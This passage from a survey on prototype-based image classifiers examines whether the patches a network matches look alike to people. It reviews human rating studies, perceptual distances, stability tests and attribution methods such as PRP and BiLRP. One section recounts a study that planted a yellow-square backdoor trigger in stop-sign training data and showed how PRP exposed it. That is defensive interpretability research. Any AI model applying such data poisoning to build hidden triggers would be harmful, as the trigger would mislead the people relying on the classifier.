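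Adamczyk and colleagues report that the similarity rating is significantly above the midpoint of 3, with p = 0.0429. Their test ranks the differences from 3 and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. With one value for each of 26 people, that sum can't exceed 351, but the published value is 3,410.5. The test must therefore have treated each rating as independent, although each person gave several. People who give one high rating tend to give others, so the true uncertainty is larger, and correcting for this would probably raise the p-value above 0.05. The safest reading is that people found these prototypes about halfway between dissimilar and very similar.

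The question was also somewhat lenient because it referred to elements of the image in general. A participant could approve of a prototype that resembled something other than the region the network had matched.

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, move further from the original design by using an image generator to create the prototypes. They too had people rate visual similarity from 1 to 5, but they don't publish the ratings. Instead, they report that participants picked the better-matching of two explanations 73% of the time on ImageNet photographs, where the alternative started from randomly chosen classes. That shows the prototypes carry some information about the image, but it is weak evidence of close visual similarity, since people would match a photograph of a tortoise to a picture of any tortoise over a picture of a random object.

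They also had people rank ProDG against two earlier methods, InfoDisent and EPIC. ProDG came first with an average rank of 1.85, ahead of InfoDisent (1.95) and EPIC (2.20). According to the text, ProDG differs significantly from InfoDisent, and InfoDisent from EPIC, but ProDG doesn't differ significantly from EPIC. This can't be right, since the same threshold applies to every pair and ProDG and EPIC are the furthest apart. A preference for one explanation over another is also as poor a measure of likeness as a forced choice between two matches.

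### What a rating can't reveal

A low rating shows that people don't find a match convincing. This is a defect in an explanation meant to convince people by showing them similar patches, and no measurement inside the network can detect it. But the rating doesn't show which feature produced the network's similarity score. A researcher would still have to edit the images to find that feature.

High ratings are even less informative. Participants would presumably accept the matching heads from Hoffmann and colleagues' half-compressed photographs, although much of the score came from compression. A prototype network could therefore do well in every study described here and still rely on something that no participant noticed.

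Ratings also depend on who gives them. Kim and colleagues point out that their participants weren't bird experts, and a birdwatcher might see a clear difference between two brown heads that non-experts find alike. Researchers sometimes replace people with a computed measure of perceptual distance, which is cheaper but has to be checked against human judgements.

Some newer studies ask people for more than an overall impression. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), 54 people looked at the patches that a single prototype had matched and decided whether they belonged together. If they didn't, participants sorted the patches into two concepts and a leftover group, which showed what each person took the prototype to mean. The study used the ten least consistent prototypes from each of three datasets, so its results can't show how common such prototypes are.

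*DisParQ* (2026) comes closer to testing simulatability. Participants see the patches that illustrate a prototype, along with a new photograph that has four marked regions. The network has identified all four regions as parts, and participants choose the one that belongs to the prototype. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Participants have no class numbers to count, so they have to work out from the pictures what the prototype responds to.

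Even a correct choice doesn't show which feature led to it, since a person could find a red foot by its colour or its shape. To narrow this down, researchers could combine ratings with Nauta and colleagues' edits. They could show people a match before and after a change of hue, and compare the drop in their ratings with the drop in the network's similarity score. If the ratings fell sharply and the score hardly changed, the person had relied on colour and the network had not, even if both had rated the original patches as similar.

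## Comparing the two kinds of similarity without human raters

People have to rate each new network's matches afresh, which is slow and expensive. Some researchers therefore calculate how alike two images should look to a person, usually with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) or DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity). Both produce a distance, so a lower number means the images should look more alike.

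### How LPIPS and DISTS work

Pixel values are a poor guide to perception. Blurring a photograph changes its appearance a lot but its pixels only a little. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared the vectors inside an image classifier instead. LPIPS runs both images through a trained network such as VGG and takes the vectors at each position in several layers. It scales them to the same length, subtracts one from the other and multiplies each difference by a learned weight. Then it squares and adds the differences, averages over positions and sums over the layers:

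LPIPS = sum over layers of the mean over positions of ‖w · (u − v)‖².

Here u and v are the scaled vectors of the two images at one position, and w holds the weights.

Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements to set the weights. People saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch with two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. The alterations included noise, blur, warping, colour shifts and JPEG compression. Even without the fitted weights, the classifier's vectors predicted the choices better than older formulas. A network with random weights did much worse.

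In every question, people compared a patch with altered copies of itself. A prototype explanation pairs patches from two photographs, usually of two different birds, and none of the questions included such a pair. LPIPS also compares images position by position, so it can give two similar wings a large distance because their feathers don't line up.

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, illustrate this problem with a photograph of grass, a JPEG-compressed copy of it and a different crop of the same grass. LPIPS places the compressed copy closer to the original, while people rate the other crop higher. Their own measure, DISTS, tolerates such differences. It uses VGG's feature maps, each of which records one feature at every position, along with the original pixels. For each map, it calculates two terms:

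texture = (2 · m₁ · m₂ + c₁) / (m₁² + m₂² + c₁)

structure = (2 · s₁₂ + c₂) / (s₁² + s₂² + c₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the map's means in the two images, s₁² and s₂² are its variances, s₁₂ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. If a feature averages 2 in one image and 4 in the other, the texture term is about 16/20, or 0.8. Rearranging the feature within an image leaves the texture term unchanged but lowers the structure term. DISTS subtracts a weighted sum of all the terms from 1. Ding and colleagues fitted the weights to human ratings of image quality, while also keeping crops of the same texture close together. The raters were again comparing a damaged image with its original.

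*Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) tests LPIPS on a harder task. Researchers constructed images that a network represents almost identically to a target photograph, then asked people whether the new image looked like the target or like another photograph. For four networks, people chose the target 98.7%, 96.0%, 82.0% and 38.8% of the time. LPIPS scored the new image as closer to the target 91.8%, 87.3%, 54.1% and 4.0% of the time. These percentages put the networks in the same order as people's choices did, but were poor estimates of how often people chose the target. They also depended on which network supplied LPIPS's vectors, with a standard deviation of 19 points for the third of the four networks.

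### The Engram Memory Network

In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) used both distances to evaluate a prototype network modelled on human memory (an engram is a memory trace). The network stores 2,000 randomly chosen training images as vectors. Over 24 steps, it repeatedly mixes a new image's vector with similar stored vectors, then shows the three most active training images as the explanation.

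The table compares the top prototype with ProtoPFormer's. ProtoPFormer is an earlier prototype network built on a transformer. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of everyday things, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and HAM10000 contains photographs of skin lesions.

| Dataset | LPIPS, ProtoPFormer | LPIPS, Engram | DISTS, ProtoPFormer | DISTS, Engram | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
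| CIFAR-10 | 0.623 | 0.538 | 0.368 | 0.322 | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.634 | 0.566 | 0.371 | 0.338 | 10% |
| MNIST | 0.306 | 0.170 | 0.222 | 0.173 | 33% |
| HAM10000 | 0.540 | 0.350 | 0.361 | 0.240 | 34% |
| CUB | 0.677 | 0.644 | 0.372 | 0.355 | 5% |

Kim and Ha report an average improvement of 17.06%. Averaging each distance over the five datasets first gives reductions of 18.4% for LPIPS and 15.7% for DISTS, and the mean of these is 17.06%. Most of the improvement comes from digits and skin lesions, and the improvement on birds is small.

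The lesion result is also partly due to a weak baseline. ProtoPFormer's accuracy on HAM10000 was 66.95% in every run, exactly the share of ordinary moles in the dataset, so it probably gave every image the same label. The Engram network's improvement over ProtoViT, which did better than ProtoPFormer on HAM10000, is about 25%. On birds, ProtoPFormer reached only 50.5% accuracy and ProtoPNet 22.4%, although other teams have trained ProtoPNets to nearly 80%.

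Having more images to choose from helps too. When the Engram network stored 200 images instead of 2,000, its LPIPS on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.540 to 0.575, and it lost about two fifths of its advantage over ProtoPFormer.

These figures are average distances between an image and the prototypes a network selected for it. The Engram network's prototypes resemble the input more closely, at least according to LPIPS and DISTS. To measure the similarity gap, Kim and Ha would also have had to check whether pairs with higher similarity scores had lower distances. The Engram network also retrieves whole images, so its results have little bearing on whether two matched patches look alike.

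Kim and Ha acknowledge that human judgements would be the ideal test and call the two distances "imperfect but scalable". They list the lack of a human study as a limitation.

Another of their tests uses labels instead of a perceptual distance. They trained networks on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, such as trees, and withheld the five narrower classes within each, such as oak and pine. The Engram network's top prototype came from the same narrow class as the input 39.9% of the time, compared with 19.5% for ProtoPFormer. Kim and Ha give the chance level as 1%, but picking at random within the correct broad category would give 20%. ProtoPFormer did no better than that, and the Engram network did about twice as well. This result is better evidence that the Engram network's prototypes share visible details with the input than the 5% reduction on birds, though two oaks can still look quite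 different.

### Judging one network with another

LPIPS and DISTS use networks trained to label ImageNet photographs, and most prototype networks start from backbones trained on the same photographs. If the backbone and the network used by LPIPS or DISTS both respond strongly to feather texture and weakly to hue, both measures will rate a green patch and a red patch with the same texture as similar, although a person sees two different colours.

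Fitting the weights to human judgements reduces this problem, but a weight can only strengthen or weaken a feature that the network already computes. Zhang and colleagues also tried fitting a measure to the judgements more directly, but that measure generalised poorly to new kinds of images.

The comparison is only partly circular. The Engram network's encoder is a transformer, while DISTS uses the older VGG design, so their errors may differ. Zhang and colleagues also found that networks trained without labels predicted human choices about as well as those trained with them, which suggests that the agreement with people doesn't depend on one set of labels. Still, disagreement between a perceptual distance and a similarity score is more useful than agreement, because it identifies a pair of patches that a person should look at, whereas agreement may come from a weakness that both networks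 share.

### A zero that counts towards "not zero"

A perfect measure of perceptual distance would still not show how the network uses a prototype after comparing it with the image. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) studied this with the handwritten digits of MNIST in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks: Can a 1 Look like a 0?* Their prototypes represent whole images and don't have to come from training images. A decoder trained with the rest of the network turns each prototype's vector into a picture.

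The network has four stacked layers of prototypes, and each layer after the first works from the distances calculated in the one before. It classified 98.05% of the test digits correctly. Prototypes in the first layer looked like clear digits, those in the second were vaguer, and those in the last two were nearly indistinguishable from one another.

The researchers then copied the prototypes from the last layer into a network with only one layer, kept them fixed and trained everything else. Accuracy stayed about the same, both with these prototypes and with random vectors in their place. The random vectors also produced sharp pictures of digits. The encoder and decoder had evidently adapted to whatever vectors they were given, so a sharp picture is no evidence that the network learned a meaningful prototype.

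In the last experiment, the network only had to separate zeros from all other digits. The four-layer version reached 99.48% accuracy, although two of its four final prototypes looked like shapeless clouds. After the researchers moved the prototypes to a one-layer network, accuracy was 99.83% and one prototype looked like a clear zero. Yet the weights linked this prototype more strongly to the "others" class (66%) than to the zero class (34%). The twelve test images closest to it in latent space were all zeros, and the network classified them all correctly.

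García-Cuesta and colleagues conclude that visual similarity need not match the model's internal representation, and that pictures of prototypes are not enough to make a model trustworthy. The second conclusion follows from the experiment, but the first is broader than this example supports. The prototype looked like a zero and lay close to zeros in latent space, so the two kinds of similarity agreed, and the mismatch was between the picture and the weight. The 66% is a proportion calculated from the weights, not a share of decisions. The label depends on the distances to all four prototypes, and the other three evidently outweighed this one whenever the image was a zero.

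ProtoPNet is less prone to this problem because each prototype starts with a positive weight for its own species. However, *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) found that the final stage of training can turn some of these weights negative. A strong match with a species' own prototype then counts against that species. A user can discover this by reading the weights, but not by comparing the patches.

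### How much a match changes when the image barely does

An edit too slight to matter to a person should hardly change the match. Researchers can test this without a model of human perception, because a slightly noisy photograph of a bird still looks like the same bird. The experiments with JPEG compression and crafted noise relied on this idea, and Huang and colleagues turned it into a standard measure, the stability score.

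They draw a 72-by-72-pixel box around a prototype's best match and list which of the 15 labelled bird parts lie inside it. Then they add random noise to the photograph and repeat the procedure. The match counts as stable if the two lists are identical. The stability score is the share of stable matches over the test images of each prototype's species, averaged over all prototypes. The consistency score is the share of prototypes whose box contains the same part in at least 80% of those images. The table gives the lowest and highest results over five backbones.

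| Network | Stability | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 19.8–28.9% | 10.0–21.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8–60.4% | 15.1–31.6% |
| ProtoPool | 55.3–62.7% | 32.4–48.5% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 53.5–64.7% | 39.9–61.4% |
| TesNet | 58.2–67.5% | 46.8–63.1% |

In ProtoPNet, noise therefore changed the list of parts in about two matches out of five. Some of these changes were smaller than a jump from head to stomach, because the labelled parts of a bird's head are close together and a small shift of the box can add or remove one. The score can also overstate stability. If a prototype matches a patch of sky before and after the noise, both lists are empty and the match counts as stable.

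The stability score depends on where a match occurs, so a similarity score could fall by half without affecting it. Schlinge and colleagues fill this gap in their comparison of ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net by measuring the relative change,

|s − s′| / s,

where s is the similarity score before the edit and s′ the score after it. A fall from 4 to 3 is a change of 25%. They also count how many places a prototype moves in the ranking of all prototypes and how far its best match moves across the grid.

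Even in PIP-Net, the most stable of the three, the prototypes' ranking fluctuated more than their scores, probably because the five highest scores are nearly equal. ProtoPNet was more sensitive on a collection of ten animal types than on birds or cars. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that it relies on simpler features when the classes are easier to tell apart. ProtoPool did better than ProtoPNet on both animal collections. Its best match sometimes moved far while the overall pattern of scores stayed much the same, which could happen if several places match almost equally well. Removing ProtoPNet's background prototypes made the rankings slightly steadier on birds and cars but did not make the predictions steadier.

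These results appear as charts, with many of the measures scaled to the highest value among the networks, so the order of the networks is clearer than the size of the differences. The score formulas also affect the comparison. In ProtoPNet, a rise in squared distance from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the score by 15%, from 4.6 to 3.9. PIP-Net uses a softmax, which converts the backbone's raw values for the different prototypes into shares that add up to 1. If one prototype leads a single competitor by 6, its share is 0.998. Cutting that lead by a third, to 4, lowers the share by less than 2%, to 0.982. Some of PIP-Net's stability may therefore come from the softmax and not from better features.

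An unstable score is good evidence of a similarity gap, because the network's response changes a lot while a person sees almost no change. A stable score is much weaker evidence that the gap is small. The prototype that showed a webbed foot but responded to red feet could keep its score through mild noise and blur, since neither removes the red. The PIP-Net prototypes that responded to coloured stickers in skin photographs could also keep their scores, because a sticker is still easy to recognise after slight noise, blur or compression. Schlinge and colleagues also found that PIP-Net's prototypes often seemed clear in a single image, but comparing them with the nearest training patches revealed mismatches.

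## Methods that trace a similarity score back to the image

Nauta and colleagues' edits can show that a score depends on a property such as hue or texture, but only if a researcher has thought to edit that property. Other methods trace the score back through the network to the image, or add information that helps people interpret a match.

### Tracing one score to pixels

ProtoPNet's pictures are a poor guide to which pixels produced a score, because they enlarge the map of scores as if each score depended only on the pixels directly beneath it. Gautam and colleagues developed Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP) to find the pixels that contributed to a score.

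PRP extends an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the units of the layer below according to how much each one contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. In PRP, the amount to divide is the similarity score. All of it goes to the best-matching position, and PRP then splits it among the 128 numbers of that patch vector. The share of each number is proportional to

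1 / (d + ε),

where d is the squared difference between the patch vector and the prototype in that number. Suppose the vectors had only three numbers, with squared differences of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The score would be 2.3, and the three numbers would get about 2.07, 0.21 and 0.02 of it. Most of the relevance therefore goes to the numbers on which the patch and the prototype agree most closely. These can include numbers that are near zero in both vectors, so PRP may also give credit for a property that both patches lack.

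Gautam and colleagues tested PRP on traffic signs. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in the training images. The resulting ProtoPNet recognised 100% of stop signs with the square and 6.5% of those without it. In ProtoPNet's own heatmaps, only two of the ten stop-sign prototypes seemed to respond to the square. Removing those two reduced accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, but retraining the final weights raised it to 88.8%, so the other eight prototypes must have encoded the square too. In a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, the PRP maps highlighted it for all ten prototypes, though more strongly for some than for others.

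They also used the square as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in the training data. They put it on 15% of the stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. The network then recognised only 1.0% of stop signs that had the square. ProtoPNet's heatmaps pointed to a single speed-limit prototype, but removing it raised accuracy to just 6.5%. According to the PRP maps, almost all the speed-limit prototypes responded to the square.

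PRP also picked out an artefact that nobody had planted. In a standard photograph collection, 15 to 20% of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet's heatmap covered both the watermark and the grass around it, while the PRP map singled out the watermark's text.

Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested PRP independently on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. They blacked out up to 2% of each photograph, starting with the pixels a method ranked highest, and averaged the share of the similarity score that remained. A lower share means the method found pixels that mattered more to the score. They also counted the matched patches that lay almost entirely on the background (less than 5% on the bird). SmoothGrads, the other method in the table, measures how sensitive the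 score is to each pixel and averages the result over noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Score remaining, ProtoPNet | Score remaining, ProtoTree | Background patches, ProtoPNet | Background patches, ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged score map | 71% | 95% | 8.8% | 51.9% |
| SmoothGrads | 66% | 82% | 6.1% | 14.5% |
| PRP | 61% | 65% | 8.0% | 0.5% |
| Random pixels | 93% | 98% | not tested | not tested |

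For ProtoTree, the enlarged map was hardly better than choosing pixels at random. It also made the network look worse than it was, because more than half of the matches seemed to show background when almost none did. The differences were smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because the researchers had cropped its photographs to the bird. These results are for a ResNet-50 backbone. With VGG-19, SmoothGrads did slightly better than PRP.

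A PRP map shows which part of the image mattered, but not which property of that part. For the prototype that showed a webbed foot but responded to red feet, an accurate map would highlight the foot whether the network relied on its colour or its webbing. Xu-Darme and colleagues similarly warn that a network can base its decision on the bird and still use information people don't understand.

### Dividing a score among pairs of features

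PRP produces one map for the test image and another for the prototype's source image, but doesn't connect them. If the eye and the beak stand out in both, the viewer has to assume that the network matched eye with eye and beak with beak. Second-order attribution connects the two images by dividing the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, begin with a network that only multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and compares the results with a dot product. The similarity of images x and x′ is then

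similarity = sum over all pairs (i, j) of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) · xᵢ · x′ⱼ,

where Wᵢ is the column of W for feature i. Each term is the contribution of one pair.

Suppose the features are hue and stripes, and the network scales hue by 0.2 and stripes by 2. It compares the patch (1, 1) with the patch (−1, 1), which has the opposite hue and the same stripes.

| Pair of features | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
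| Hue and hue | 0.2² × 1 × (−1) | −0.04 |
| Stripes and stripes | 2² × 1 × 1 | 4 |
| Hue and stripes, in either order | no overlap in W | 0 |
| Total | | 3.96 |

The similarity comes almost entirely from the stripes. The total would have been 4.04 if the hues had matched, so the difference in hue, which a person would notice first, lowers the similarity by only 2%.

ProtoPNet compares vectors by distance. After scaling, the two patches are (0.2, 2) and (−0.2, 2), and their squared distance is 0.16, all of it from hue because the stripes are identical. Their cosine similarity is 3.96 / 4.04, or 0.98, and the stripes still account for nearly all of it. Second-order attribution therefore suits cosine networks better than the original ProtoPNet, since dividing up a dot product shows what two patches share, while dividing up a distance shows what separates them.

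Deep networks aren't linear, so Eberle and colleagues developed BiLRP, which applies relevance propagation to both images. For each number in the final vector, it traces that number back to the pixels of each image and multiplies the two resulting maps. Adding up these products gives a contribution for every pair of locations, one in each image. If the network's layers add no constants, these contributions sum exactly to the similarity.

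A vector of h numbers requires 2h backward passes. For VGG-16, Eberle and colleagues used a random projection to reduce the final layer to 100 numbers, which still required 200 passes for each pair of images. ProtoPNet's 128 numbers would require 256 passes, although a developer could store the results of the 128 passes for the prototype's source image.

They tested BiLRP on a small network trained to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, a task where the true matches are known. The pairs BiLRP identified were closer to the true matches than those from three simpler methods.

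On photographs, BiLRP often found sensible matches, such as the eyes of two birds. But in one comparison, the similarity between two pictures of large animals came from a small white calf at the side of one picture. In frames from a football video, part of the similarity came from a corner flag behind the moving player, and in a golf video, part of it came from a small red object in the grass. Someone who saw only the high similarity would probably have concluded that the network recognised the player in different poses.

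### Hidden clues in medical images and photographs

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP to check whether networks trained without class labels relied on misleading clues. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. One of the networks was PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The researchers merged a large, older collection of chest X-rays without COVID-19 with a smaller, mixed collection that included COVID-19 cases. In two example pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, BiLRP traced the similarity to written annotations on both images.

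A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's vectors reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. On the mixed collection alone, it reached 75.2% and wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The annotations are a plausible cause of these errors, but the accuracy figures alone don't prove it.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is stronger, because the researchers also changed the clue and measured the effect on accuracy. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers put the logo on every truck picture, so that it no longer helped to identify the type of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. In pictures of people with fish, two networks trained on unlabelled photographs, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people and not to the fish. On a balanced set in which every picture included a person, accuracy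 at telling fish apart fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

### Pairwise methods for newer networks

Most recent work on pairwise attribution concerns CLIP and its successors, which compare images with captions. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, use a method called integrated Jacobians. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input changes. The method starts from an uninformative input, such as a black image, and averages the Jacobian over 50 steps on the way to the real one. The contribution of feature i in one input and feature j in the other is

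(aᵢ − rᵢ) · (sum over k of Jₖᵢ · J′ₖⱼ) · (bⱼ − sⱼ),

where a and b are the inputs, r and s are their uninformative starting points, J and J′ are the averaged Jacobians, and k runs over the numbers in the output vectors. With starting points of zero, the formula gives the same −0.04 and 4 for the hue and stripes example. In deep networks it can differ from BiLRP, which, as the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains, approximates the network's calculations as linear around a reference input.

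Moeller and colleagues tested whether the image patch most strongly linked to a word lay inside the box around the object the word named. On a set of everyday photographs, using the original CLIP, it did 79.0% of the time with their method and 54.6% with the best of the other methods. They also examined around 200 clear failures for each of three models. About half came from scenes such as bathrooms and offices, where certain objects usually appear together and the model has difficulty telling them apart.

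The method also works for two photographs, which is the case closest to a prototype explanation, but the main tests used captions. Moeller and colleagues warn that their attributions aren't guaranteed to be faithful. The method traces the similarity only as far as a late layer, where each position already contains information from elsewhere in the image.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes FIxLIP, which hides random sets of image patches and words, records how the similarity changes, and fits a contribution to each patch, word and pair. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any network design. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 word pieces produce 25,425 pairs, so the researchers recommend estimating only the most promising ones. Heavily masked images can be unlike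 anything the network was trained on, so FIxLIP can favour masks that leave most of the input visible.

Two 2026 papers extend this work. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* turns ordinary heatmap methods into pairwise ones for CLIP, SigLIP-2 and MetaCLIP-2, and reports that existing pairwise methods are much slower. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* uses integrated Jacobians on CLIP to predict which parts of a picture people look at.

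All of these studies explain ordinary encoders. The methods should also work on prototype networks, because projection ties each prototype to a training image that can serve as the other half of the pair. But a pairwise map of two photographs would only link places in one to places in the other. It could show that the network matched a foot with a foot, but not whether the match was due to colour or shape.

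### Showing several patches for each prototype

A viewer can sometimes identify the property behind a similarity score by comparing more examples. ProtoConcepts, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, represents a prototype as a ball in latent space instead of a single point. Every patch vector inside it gets the same score, and the explanation shows several training patches from inside the ball. Training pulls patches towards the balls while keeping the balls small. The network needs no projection, and it discards any ball that contains no training patch.

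Because all patches in the ball get the same score, a ball that contains both a red throat and a grey one shows that the network doesn't require a red throat for a full match. Ma and colleagues give the example of the male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet's single prototype shows a red throat, which also distinguishes the male from the female. The ProtoConcepts version includes both red and grey throats, and the patches seem to share a grey head, a white breast and the transition between them.

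Drawing conclusions from what the patches share is harder, because the score may depend on only one of several shared properties, or on one that viewers don't notice, such as compression. Elhadri and colleagues also point out in their survey of prototype networks that viewers still have to work out for themselves which concept the network is comparing.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the extra patches help people. Participants saw ten photographs, each with explanations for the network's two most likely species, and guessed which species the network had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, where random guessing would give 50%. The difference is statistically significant, but the extra patches also show more of what each species looks like, so participants may have become better at recognising the bird without understanding any single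 prototype better. The two classifiers were about equally accurate, at 80.7% for ProtoConcepts and 80.1% for ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-161 backbone.

### Descriptions written by another model

A written description could name the property directly. Ma and colleagues suggest using vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, to give prototypes explicit meaning. They also note that some visual patterns, such as certain kinds of breast tissue in a mammogram, have no established name.

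Researchers already use such descriptions for other parts of neural networks. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) uses the model LLaVA-72B to describe features extracted by a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks another network's vectors into features, only a few of which are active at a time. LLaVA-72B then classifies each description as scene, object, part, material, texture or colour.

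This would be a convenient way to label 2,000 prototypes, but both steps can introduce errors. The describing model is given the pictures but not the prototype network's calculations. For the prototype with the webbed foot, it might well write "webbed foot", as a person would, although the network responds to red. The sorting step uses only the written description, so it would file the prototype under "part". It also allows just one category, which doesn't suit a prototype that depends on both colour and texture.

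The choice of describing model also matters, since Athreya and Malladi found that recent models differ widely in how closely their colour judgements match people's. But a model whose visual judgements match people's could repeat the mistake that makes a prototype misleading.

No published study appears to have tested written descriptions of prototypes. A suitable test would use each description to predict the network's scores on new patches. If the description "webbed foot" were correct, grey webbed feet should score higher than red feet without webbing.

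### Proving which scores are enough for a decision

Even if people understood every match, the few shown in an explanation might not account for the label. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary five-prototype network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score in image A | Score in image B |
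|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal penguin's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal penguin's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Total for emperor | | | 47 | 137 |
| Total for royal | | | 115 | 115 |

In both images the strongest match is the royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. An explanation that shows only the strongest match would be the same for both, but the network labels image A a royal penguin and image B an emperor.

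An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's scores or distances that guarantees its label, so any other image for which those facts hold must get the same label. For image A, the two highest scores are enough. If the royal beak scores 8, the emperor's neck patch scores 3 and nothing else scores above 3, the emperor's total is highest when its beak and the shared belly prototype both score 3. Assuming that no score is negative, the royal penguin gets 95 points to the emperor's 81 in the worst case, so the label is always royal penguin.

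Explanations for real networks are far longer. In 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to other prototype networks and tested it on CUB. For ProtoPNet, guaranteeing a label took an average of 314 scores, about a sixth of the usual 2,000 prototypes, and the calculation took about a second. PIP-Net required only 18 scores on average, partly because few of its prototypes affect any one class.

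Other versions of the method use the geometry of latent space. If a patch vector is very close to one prototype, it must be far from any prototype that is far from that one, so one distance limits many others. On CUB, the slower of two such versions took an average of 41 minutes per image for ProtoPNet and still listed 1,349 pairs of patches and prototypes. Both versions ran out of time for TesNet and a network with Gaussian prototypes.

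The guarantee applies only to the step from scores to label. Because the proof takes each score as given, the guarantee would also hold in Hoffmann and colleagues' half-compressed networks, where a high score could come from compression artefacts.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it can show | Feature or place | Faithfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRP | Which pixels contributed to one score | Place | Better than enlarged score maps in deletion tests, but approximate | One backward pass per prototype |
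| BiLRP | Which parts of two images match | Pairs of places | Close to the known answer in a small test, but untested on prototypes | 200 backward passes per pair with VGG-16 |
| ProtoConcepts | Which training patches get the same score | Neither, since the viewer infers the feature | The equal scores are exact, but the inference may be wrong | Training a modified network |
| Written descriptions | What the prototype's picture seems to show | Named feature | Untested for prototypes | Running a vision-language model on each prototype |
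| Abductive explanations | Which scores or distances guarantee the label | Neither | Proven for the label, but not for the cause of a score | From about a second to 41 minutes per image for ProtoPNet on CUB |

Only written descriptions name a feature explicitly, but they have the weakest connection to the network's calculations. Abductive explanations have the strongest guarantee, but they don't explain what each score means. For a single suspicious match, PRP is a good place to start because it takes little computation and can reveal a watermark or sticker that nobody thought to look for. Pairwise attribution is worth the extra computation when it is unclear which parts of the two images the network matched.

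To find out which property mattered at that place, a researcher still has to change it and recompute the score, unless the network was designed to keep properties such as colour separate. A written description can suggest what to change. If it mentions webbing and PRP highlights the foot, recolouring only the foot would test whether the score depends on colour, which the description left out.

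## Networks redesigned to match patches as people do

Each redesign of a prototype network is based on a guess about why the network's matches look wrong to people. If the redesigned network agrees with people more closely, that supports the guess. But most redesigns changed several things at once, and few of their designers asked people whether the new matches look more alike.

### PIP-Net and two views of one patch

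Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, attribute this disagreement to training that relies only on class labels. ProtoPNet is trained on the assumption that images of one class share the same prototypes, so it can learn similar vectors for patches that have only the label in common. In their toy example, the children in a picture are happy whenever it contains a sun or a dog. One prototype is enough for the happy class if the network gives suns and dogs the same vector. A person who is shown a sun to represent that prototype won't expect it to match a dog.

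In PIP-Net, each number in a patch vector is the softmax share of one prototype, so the network has no separate prototype vectors and needs no projection. The explanation shows the ten training patches with the highest share for a prototype.

Training starts without labels. The network receives two altered copies of an image and compares their vectors at each position. If z′ and z″ are the two vectors, the alignment loss at that position is

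−log(z′ · z″).

With only three prototypes, it works like this:

| Shares in one view | Shares in the other view | z′ · z″ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | 0.18 | 1.71 |

Two identical vectors still incur a loss if each is split between prototypes, so training pushes each patch towards a single prototype. The network could reduce this loss to zero by giving every patch in every image the same prototype, so another term penalises prototypes that are absent from a whole batch of images. After ten passes through the training images, PIP-Net adds the labels and trains for 60 more with all the terms.

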